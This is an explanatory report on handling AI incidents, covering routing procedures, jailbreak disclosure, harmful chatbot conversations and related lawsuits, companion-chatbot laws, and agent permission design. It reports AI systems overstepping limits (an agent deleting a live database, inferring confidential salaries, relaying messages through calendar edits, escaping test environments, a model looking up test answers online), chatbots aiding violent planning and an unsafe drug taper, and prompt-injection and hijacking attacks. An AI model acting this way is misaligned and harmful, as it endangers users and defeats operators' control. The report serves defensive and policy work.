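ExecutiveGov reports that participants found gaps at most stages of incident response. Ordinary monitoring watches networks, devices and logins, so it can miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent that can reach other services through its tools. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, and the records they need may belong to a model provider, a reseller or a cloud company. Participants wanted contracts that require vendors to report incidents and supply evidence. MeriTalk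 adds that investigators want to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these may contain sensitive information that somebody else has a duty to protect.

Participants also asked for consistent terms for classifying incidents. Without them, reports can go to the wrong team. For example, if the shop reports "misuse" and its software supplier uses that word only for customers who break the rules, the report goes to the abuse team, even if the shop meant that the agent had misused a tool.

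In the planned revision of SP 800-61, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines and expects the scope to change as it receives comments. It also plans a standing community of interest on AI incidents and may revise its guidance on logging and information sharing.

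Raunak and Cihon proposed this split in the workshop's opening slides. Their first category, attacks on AI, included prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data. Their second, misuse and malfunction, included hallucinations, reward hacking, help with a bioweapon, and chatbots that encourage delusions or self-harm. Their working definition of the second category required harm to have occurred. The phrase "may cause harm" is broader and would include the malicious code that a maintainer rejected during the UK tests in July.

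Part B would therefore put a harmful conversation and a runaway agent in the same guide, although different people usually have to deal with them. A hijacked agent that did the same thing as the runaway agent would presumably fall under Part A. NIST sorts by cause, whereas the three companies mostly sort by effect. Effect is the better basis for deciding whom to call first, because staff can see that customer records have leaked long before they know why. They can work out which part of SP 800-61 applies once they know the cause.

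### Four questions for whoever is on duty

An organisation could turn this into a short routing procedure. The person who receives the report asks four questions and calls the relevant team as soon as an answer identifies it.

1. **Is a person in danger?** If so, call the safety staff who handle such conversations, before asking anything else. They also decide whether to involve the police.
2. **Is it still happening?** If an agent is still acting, or an intruder is still logged in, call whoever can stop it, which usually means security.
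3. **Did anything outside the conversation change?** Payments, deleted files and sent messages all count, and so does data reaching someone who shouldn't have it. If nothing changed, the report goes to the safety team, and also to the abuse team if the user was trying to do harm.
4. **Under whose authority did it change?** If a user exploited the service through their own account, call the abuse team. If an attacker used somebody else's access, call security. If the organisation's own agent acted with valid credentials, call security and the team that runs the agent.

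The first answer to the third question is often wrong because the person reporting sees only the conversation. Someone should check the tool-call log before accepting a "no", and "unknown" should count as a "yes" until they have.

The table applies the questions to six reports that the shop might receive.

| Report | Danger? | Still happening? | Outside change? | Whose authority? | Whom to call |
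|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot swears at a customer | No | No | No | None used | Safety |
| A customer tells lies to get refunds from the agent | No | No | Yes | The customer's own account | Abuse |
| Hidden text in an email makes the agent forward customer records | No | Yes | Yes | The shop's, borrowed by an attacker | Security, then safety |
| The agent emails insults to customers | No | Yes | Yes | The shop's | Security and safety |
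| A user asks the chatbot how to find and hurt a former partner | Yes | Yes | No | None used | Safety and abuse |
| The agent publishes a customer's address, and strangers threaten her | Yes | Yes | Yes | The shop's | Safety and security |

Two teams have to start work at the same time when a person is in danger and somebody also has to close an account or halt an agent. The same applies when the outside change is itself harmful text, as with the insulting emails. Security can stop the agent from sending more, but another team has to assess the emails already sent and write to the customers.

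The forwarded records also need two teams because security can block the attacker's email and cut off the agent's access tonight, but the model will still follow the next hidden instruction unless someone changes how it behaves or what it can reach. Attackers can also combine software flaws with weaknesses in the model. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a test in which a NIST centre combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking to gain remote control of ChatGPT Agent sessions and impersonate users. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. If separate teams had received the software flaws and the hijacking, each might have rated its part as minor.

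When two teams are involved, one person should be responsible for the report until both have finished. The procedure also needs to allow for referrals to people outside the three teams. After *Moffatt*, for example, a lawyer should see a conversation in which a chatbot promises a customer a refund, even though the promise changed nothing in the shop's systems.

### Is a text-only jailbreak a security flaw?

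The four questions don't suit jailbreaks well. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Nobody is in immediate danger, nothing outside the conversation has changed, and the researcher used only their own account. The report therefore goes to the safety team as a content problem, the same classification as a report of a chatbot swearing.

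The best reason not to send a text-only jailbreak to the security team is that the user hasn't gained access to anything off limits. Security teams defend the boundaries between users, and between users and the company's systems, and a jailbreak that yields only text crosses neither. TecnetOne, a security vendor, describes a dispute over Copilot in which Microsoft made this argument. A researcher named Russell had reported ways to push the assistant past its intended limits. Microsoft replied that the effects stayed within the user's own session, with no unauthorised access to data, so the reports did not describe vulnerabilities. OpenAI's point about discrete bugs also supports this routing, since a security engineer who receives a jailbreak may have no line of code to correct.

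Those who disagree say the safeguard is a boundary. The developer put it between the user and information that could help kill people, and a prompt that defeats it does what an attacker wants, even if no data moves. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, revised in 2025, classes jailbreaks as "misuse" attacks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disputes the claim that jailbreaks can't be fixed. It argues that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. That may be a little unfair to OpenAI, whose security bounty extends its legal protection to research on model behaviour, though it pays nothing for the results.

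Engineers can act on reports of particular vulnerabilities. Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that its findings led to changes in the products and in the training of their classifiers. But UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) says that AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. Fixing one jailbreak does not eliminate the others, but the same is true of software bugs, and companies don't treat that as a reason to stop accepting bug reports.

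OpenAI has already made an exception to its own rule. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. The winning prompt would have produced only text, yet the reward was more than three times the highest in the later safety bounty. A bounty can evidently handle jailbreaks if the company specifies the questions and what counts as success. This weakens the argument that jailbreaks are unsuitable for bounties, at least for the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI is surely still right to exclude jailbreaks that produce rude language.

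How staff handle a report matters more than its label. The safety team needs to fix a jailbreak that reliably yields weapons advice, but the report also calls for routine security work, such as keeping the details private until there is a fix and searching the logs for anyone who has used the same prompt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI favour borrowing from security practice in this way. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think bounties for bypassed safeguards could help in the way vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software. They also warn, according to Professional Security, that a company may mishandle the reports it receives if it lacks sound processes behind such a programme.

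A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks (prompts that work across a range of forbidden requests) coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. If the researcher's pathogen prompt also works on a competitor's chatbot, the company that received the report should tell the competitor privately. Security teams have long done this for flaws in shared software, which is another reason to involve them.

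## Handling harmful conversational outputs

Staff can route a report only after the harmful text is detected, and on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, software has to detect most of it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles violent conversations, from automated flag to police call.

### From an automated flag to a decision

OpenAI scans what users write and monitors their account activity. It uses classifiers and reasoning models to interpret text, and blocklists and hash-matching to find known terms or known illegal files. These tools only flag content for a closer look. They can mistake a thriller writer's notes for a murder plan, or miss a real plan that unfolds over weeks in messages that each look harmless.

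A company needs a separate threshold for each consequence of a flag, because the number of false flags it should accept depends on what the flag leads to. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic describes flagging broadly enough to include people who want to help a friend or are writing fiction about suicide. These flags trigger a banner on Claude.ai that points to a helpline. Showing the banner to a novelist by mistake does her almost no harm, but closing her account or sending police to her home because of the same flag would harm her seriously.

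Meanwhile the model has to reply, either by refusing or by giving a safe completion, which answers the acceptable part of a request and leaves out details that would help someone do harm. It chooses within seconds and usually can't verify who is asking, so it may turn away a historian or play along with someone dangerous. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates in sessions that lasted hours. ChatGPT reportedly went along and advised him where to enter the building. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

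Refusal rates are an imperfect measure of this step. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a second-hand summary of testimony to a British public inquiry, reports that ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80% for other models. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism produced the figures. The gap is worrying, but counting refusals can make a harmless safe completion look like a failure. The summary also gets the date of another attack wrong, so its numbers may also be inaccurate.

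If software flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. Reviewers can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Their review corrects many of the software's errors, but they have only what the user typed, so they can't tell whether the user owns a gun or is writing a screenplay.

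After a serious breach, OpenAI aims to disable the account at once, ban the user's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In October 2026 the company also announced a milder option. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. A ban stops one account from getting more help, but it doesn't change what the user intends to do, and the company may no longer be able to see what they are doing.

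Engineers also have to correct whatever produced the harmful text. They can edit a system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining a model takes far longer. The usual mistakes are fixing only the example in the complaint and blocking so much that the model also refuses ordinary questions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that after the parents of a teenager who had died sued OpenAI, the company stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, then relaxed some restrictions on mental-health topics a month later.

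Emergency referral, in which the company contacts the police or a family member, comes last in this sequence, but it can't wait for the other steps if a person is in danger.

### Four cases that need different handling

Reviewers would serve people badly if they applied every step of the same sequence to every case. The table shows a reasonable way to divide the work.

| Case | First response | The user's account | Lasting correction | Outside contact |
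|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive text | Stop or replace the reply | Warn the user only if they provoked it deliberately | Prompt, filter or training | Rarely any |
| False statements people rely on | Correct the answer and warn those who received it | Leave it alone | Better sources or training, or withdrawal of the model | Whoever can limit the damage, such as a doctor |
| Help with a crime or weapon | Refuse, or leave out the practical details | Restrict or ban | Close the gap that let the answer through | Police, if the threat is serious |
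| Risk of suicide or violence | Calm the conversation and offer human help | Avoid a ban for suicidal thoughts alone | Better recognition of warning signs | Crisis service, family or police |

Offensive text is the case closest to ordinary content moderation. If the shop's chatbot insults a customer, somebody should apologise and find out why it happened.

False statements, like the one about bereavement fares in *Moffatt*, are harder to detect. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* describes Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February. The New York Times found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times.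 A check for medical danger would have had many chances to flag these conversations, which a filter for threats or slurs would have missed. The useful response would have been to send her to a doctor.

Companies have to decide how much information about crimes and weapons to withhold from people with legitimate reasons for asking. The rules OpenAI announced in October, as Constantin describes them, will stop ChatGPT from reconstructing past mass attacks for anyone, even if the details are available elsewhere online. Teenagers will also get no practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no violent intent. This will frustrate some students, though they can still ask how attacks affected the victims and how to spot warning signs.

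A person at risk of suicide needs support rather than enforcement, because a ban might cut off a conversation in which the chatbot was encouraging them to call someone. But a helpline number isn't an adequate response to every crisis. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of 29 apps that advertise mental-health support. None responded adequately as the simulated user's suicidal risk increased. A threat to someone else is different because the person in danger isn't part of the conversation and can't ask for help.

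### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

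OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered a ban and a police referral. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, although it had a system for catching banned users who return.

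Accounts of OpenAI's internal decision conflict. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the victims' lawsuits allege that the safety team recommended a referral and that company leaders vetoed it. The lawsuits also claim that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, but his quoted remarks don't address whether staff recommended a referral. Mint, citing people familiar with the matter, also reports that employees argued for one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

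The clearest change since then is a broader definition of a credible threat. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who may be about to commit an attack even if they never mention its "target, means, and timing". Mental-health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. O'Leary stated that the company would have referred the account under the new rules.

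She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention anyone rechecking old bans under the looser criteria. A company that loosens its criteria should recheck old bans, at least for its most serious recent cases, because the people it banned may still be dangerous.

### When to tell the police or a family

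OpenAI's threshold for notifying police is a risk of harm to others that is both imminent and credible. A detailed fantasy may be neither. A threat to kill somebody next year may be credible without being imminent, and an angry message about tonight may be imminent only if the user means it.

Some cases are easy to classify. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described in detail how he would kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. An employee had reviewed the messages after the software flagged them. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from contacting her or owning firearms. His messages identified a target and described a plan, so they would probably have met even a strict threshold for escalation.

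The Texas teenager was a harder case. Mint reports that he uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided against calling the police, and as far as employees knew, he had not committed any violence. That doesn't prove the decision was right or wrong, because he might have been harmless or the company might have been lucky. OpenAI did report a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a school shooting.

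OpenAI's lawyers had argued for more privacy. The company also noted that reporting too many users could do harm, particularly by distressing young people and their families when police arrive unannounced. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some may stop looking for help if they expect a police officer to read the conversation.

False alarms are also hard to avoid when real attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack. The software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. Even if reviewers dismissed 99% of the false flags and, improbably, none of the real ones, the police would receive about 500 mistaken referrals along with the 90 correct ones.

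Those who want a lower threshold can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a family can usually recover from a mistaken visit, whereas a missed attack can kill eight people. Police can also check facts that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user has access to weapons or has made threats before. The reviewer therefore only needs to be sure that somebody with better information should look, not that an attack is coming. British Columbia also raises OpenAI's privacy policy in its own lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the policy in force in June 2025 already allowed OpenAI to share users' data with authorities to protect the public, but didn't require it to.

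The argument for a lower threshold seems stronger when trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and want to call the police. Overruling them should at least require a written reason from somebody who has read it too. The argument is weaker when only software has processed the conversation, because a lower threshold would then mostly add mistakes.

According to Mint, OpenAI made roughly 15 to 30 law enforcement referrals a year before the shooting. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, at least 25 times the earlier pace. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the new figure, and the older range comes from unnamed sources. The total also does not show how many referrals the police found useful. Looser criteria, better detection and a rise in dangerous conversations could all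 have increased it.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027. It will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. A count of referrals that led police to a real threat would be more useful than another total.

The company's other published figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Software can recognise a known illegal image far more reliably than an intention to kill. The page also lists 28 emergency requests for data, in which a government agency approached OpenAI rather than the reverse. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings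 as suspensions and, when one piece of content leads to several actions, counts each action separately. The suspensions category therefore overstates the number of people banned.

Telling a family raises other problems. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what parents need to keep the child safe, and they can't read the conversations. Since July 2026 OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. For some teenagers, though, the parent is the source of the distress. In April the company promised a similar option for adults, who could name a trusted contact in advance. That is a good way to respect an adult's choice, but it won't help people who never name anyone. Anthropic's protocol relies on helplines and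 mentions neither police nor family, though the company has separate internal procedures for concerns that other people report.

### What families allege and what courts have decided

Most lawsuits over chatbot-linked deaths claim that the chatbot encouraged the death, that it gave dangerous advice, or that the company knew of a danger and told nobody.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It argues that he misused the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide, and that the family quoted his chats selectively in their complaint. The full logs are under seal. The dispute over context may well matter in court, but the terms of service are a weak answer to the safety problem. A suicidal teenager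 is unlikely to consult them, and the company still needs systems that respond when someone breaks its rules.

Other families have made similar claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports that the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, says ChatGPT romanticised death to him. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suit in which the parents of Mathias, who was in Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life and that nobody warned them in the 23 days before he died.

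Some suits concern the deaths of people other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates have sued. The estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT failed to recognise the threat from the accused gunman, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

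The Tumbler Ridge shooting has led to the largest group of lawsuits. Tom's Hardware counts 37 filed in the US before British Columbia and the local school district sued in September 2026. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. It wants the shooter's chat logs, changes to ChatGPT and money for a new school. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's attorney general, who says OpenAI gave the logs to the federal police after the attack but refused to give them to the province. The complaint also criticises OpenAI's published guidelines for its models because they advised ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that eight US states also sued in October, alleging harm to users, especially teenagers.

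Courts have decided very little of this. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg let the Soelberg estate's case continue alongside the state court case over the death of Soelberg's mother. OpenAI had called the two suits an improper attempt to recover twice for the same events, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but the judge found the allegations different enough for both to proceed. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death. No court had ruled on the Wan family's allegations when City News Service reported them, shortly after the parents filed suit on 27 October.

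### Duties on companion chatbots

Legislators have begun to set rules without waiting for the courts. California's governor approved SB 243 in October 2025, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) gives 15 July 2026 as the start date for China's interim measures. Both sets of rules apply to chatbots that sustain something like a relationship, but not to bots used only for customer service, so they don't cover the shop's chatbot.

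The table draws on the text of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and, for China, on Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

| Duty | California | China |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol to prevent such content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Produce no content that encourages self-harm; calm users in extreme distress; contact a guardian or emergency contact if a life is at risk |
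| Disclosure | Say the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and always to known minors | Tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Breaks | Remind known minors every three hours | Remind users who show signs of dependence every two hours |
| Minors | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; get a guardian's consent for other services to under-14s |
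| Oversight | Report yearly to the state's suicide-prevention office from July 2027 | Assess safety before launch, and again at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
| Penalties | People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Fines of up to about $30,000, and orders to suspend the service |

California's annual reports will state how many times each operator referred users to a crisis service. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in distress or if the operator's software has become more sensitive. It also won't show whether anyone called the helpline. But the law requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods, which should rule out the crudest keyword lists.

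China's rules regulate more of the conversation itself. They forbid verbal abuse that damages a user's dignity, along with emotional manipulation and excessive flattery, and they treat dependence as a danger for adults as well as children. Just Security argues that the United States should adopt similar federal rules, since its state laws concentrate on children and suicide. But the Chinese measures also ban content that offends "socialist core values", so a government that copied them in full would also adopt political censorship.

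The biggest practical difference between the Californian and Chinese rules is the duty to contact somebody. A Californian operator can comply by showing a suicidal user a hotline number, whereas a Chinese provider has to collect an emergency contact in advance and reach that person promptly. Contacting that person could save a user who would never have called a hotline. But the provider's software and staff must decide when to do it, a decision OpenAI reserves for rare cases, and if they are wrong, they will have told a user's relative something the user never said to anyone.

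## Setting an agent's permissions

A company can decide which tools, accounts and data an agent will have before it starts work, whereas it can't list in advance everything a chatbot might write. These permissions limit the damage if something goes wrong, and they also determine what counts as a violation. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $40 for a kettle that arrived with a small dent. A manager might find that too generous, but without a written limit she can only call it poor judgment, because the agent had a refund tool and an instruction to help customers. Under a written limit of $25, the same refund would be a violation that staff could log, count and escalate.

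The written task scope and the technical permissions rarely match exactly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents can respect their permissions and still exceed the scope of a task. In one example from Anthropic's filing to NIST (2026), a user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, and the agent deletes everything that fits either. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information that it was allowed to read. The email deletion looks like a misreading of an ambiguous request, but the salary case is harder to classify. If the company had only closed off the personnel system, the agent broke no stated rule, but if it had written that salaries were confidential,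 the agent did something forbidden.

An action alone often doesn't show whether the agent was authorised to take it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of software that screens agents' actions, therefore presents each of its 50 scenarios under four different sets of authorisation. Practice 1 of the October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA calls for a clearly stated scope. For the shop, that might be: "Refund only the customer in the open ticket, only for the order she is asking about, and never more than $25 without approval."

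### The working parts

The fullest government advice for companies that use agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA, and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. Its general rule is that companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The shop's agent handles home addresses and money, so the rule, read literally, may exclude it. Most of the technical controls in practice 1 of the October guidance would work in a shop too.

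The six agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. If the shop's agent logs in as Maria from support, the records will attribute its refunds to her, and nobody can cut off the agent without locking Maria out as well. The agencies also recommend a register of approved agents, so that systems can refuse any agent that isn't on it.

Credentials, such as the keys or tokens a program presents instead of a password, should expire when the job ends. Systems should also check an agent's authority at every request. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a support agent keeps relying on permissions from start-up after an attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool. The attacker reaches sensitive account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A token that works for one order for ten minutes would be useless to a thief the next day,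 but it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing it before it expires.

Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, applies to data as well as tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can use the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. The agencies add that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

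A network allowlist names the addresses an agent can contact and blocks all others. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend a strict one where possible, with any permitted traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The shop's agent needs to reach the order database, the payment company and perhaps a courier, but not the rest of the internet. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection during a test to look up the answers on GitHub. An allowlist that left out GitHub would have prevented that. However, an allowlist may not be enough to contain a very capable agent. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and the October guidance accordingly tells operators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

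Practice 1 also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator creates a fresh environment for each task and deletes it afterwards, so one run can't leave files or instructions for the next. This works only with network limits, because deleting a test machine would not have removed the public messages that later agents found in the UK tests. Starting fresh also clears mistakes from an agent's memory. Anthropic warns that, even without an attacker, an agent can save a wrong inference and later treat it as settled. But a customer who has explained her problem twice will want the agent to remember it, so the shop would have to keep some records and check them.

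Spending limits need a cap on the total as well as on each payment. With only a $25 cap on each refund, an agent that pays 400 wrong refunds overnight could cost the shop $10,000. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the NIST filings, mentions a Docusign scenario in which a $1 million contract renewal goes through without a checkpoint.

The last control is to require a person's approval for actions that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets and the deletion of critical records as examples, and want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it would not ask for approval when it mistook a harmful action for a harmless one.

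### A permission table for the shop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes three settings that users of its Claude apps can choose for each action: always allow, needs approval, or block. The table applies them to the shop's agent, using illustrative amounts and choices.

| Action | Default | Approver | Can the shop undo it? | Alert if the agent breaches the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Allow, for the customer in the open ticket | None | No, once somebody has seen the data | Request for another customer's order: block it and tell security that day, or at once if it happens again |
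| Draft a reply | Allow, but the agent can't send it | The employee who sends it | Yes, until she sends it | Attempt to send: block it and tell the team that runs the agent |
| Refund up to $25 | Allow once per order, up to $500 a day in total | None | Sometimes, if the customer or payment company cooperates | Second refund on an order, or an attempt to pass the daily total: suspend refunds and call the duty engineer |
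| Refund above $25 | Needs approval | A supervisor | Sometimes, as above | Payment with no recorded approval: halt the agent and call security at once |
| Delete an account | Block | None; a manager deletes accounts by hand | Only from a backup | Any attempt: halt the agent and call security |

The shop lets the agent read orders without asking, but only for one customer at a time, which keeps the worst case small. Disclosures can't be undone, so if irreversibility alone decided the defaults, the agent would have to ask before reading any order, which would make it useless.

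Without the limit of one small refund per order, the agent could refund $100 as four payments of $25, each within its permissions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general problem that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A supervisor who sees only "refund $25" would have no reason to object to the fourth payment.

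An agent that asks for approval of a $40 refund has done what the table requires, and an alert would only annoy people. If the agent tries to pay the $40 without asking and the payment system stops it, the shop has a near-miss. If the money goes out with no approval on record, the shop has an incident. A control has also failed, so the table sends that alert to security even if the customer deserved the refund.

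*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who reviews an agent's work should have the expertise to judge it and should not benefit from approving it. For example, a support employee whose bonus depends on closing tickets quickly gains from every refund she approves without checking. A supervisor with no such target would be a better reviewer if she knows the refund policy.

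### Rules outside the model

The shop can tell the model in its system prompt never to refund more than $25, or it can program the payment system to refuse any larger refund that lacks an approval. The model will usually follow the instruction, but its next action also depends on the customer's emails and anything else it has read. The payment system checks only the amount and whether a larger refund has been approved, so the emails don't affect the result.

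Replit's coding agent deleted the live database despite its instructions. A read-only login would have prevented this. Blocking outgoing form submissions could likewise have stopped Anthropic's agent from submitting the government form.

Enforcement outside the model was a major theme of the inquiry that NIST (2026) opened in January on the security of AI agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam count more than 80 substantive comments. They report that several companies, including Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and agents, want at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same request. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of Perplexity's filing, draws on the company's experience with agents that millions of people use. Two research organisations cited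 attacks that adapt to a model's defences and succeed more than 90% of the time. On that evidence, a company can't rely on the model's refusal as a control. Some commenters sell enforcement or identity products, but the argument doesn't depend on their commercial interest.

Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, among the supporters of such a layer, but the Forum's own filing is milder. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls for combining deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses", since ordinary controls can govern an agent's environment but weren't designed for the risks inside the model and its harness. The Forum also says that guidance on granting agents access to tools still has significant gaps.

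The Forum has a point, because a fixed rule can check only what someone has been able to specify. A program can compare $40 with $25, but it can't detect that an agent has worked out a colleague's salary from documents the agent was allowed to read. Anthropic also describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which the calendar software would treat as an authorised edit.

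*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes combining the two approaches. Checkpoints between the agent and the company's systems intercept each request. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and slower software that interprets meaning handles those that depend on context or purpose. The policies are in a separate part of the network where the agent can't modify them. The shop could do a simple version of this by having the payment system enforce fixed limits on refunds and a second model check whether a reply promises the customer money.

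Deterministic rules can also contain mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found many with formally specified policies but none with a proof that the enforcement is correct. The survey also doesn't count a system as deterministic if a language model writes the enforcement code. This criterion is useful for checking vendors' claims, because a fixed rule written by a model may contain the model's errors.

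### Approval fatigue

Rules outside the model often require a person's approval, and people get tired of being asked. Most of the data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

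Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

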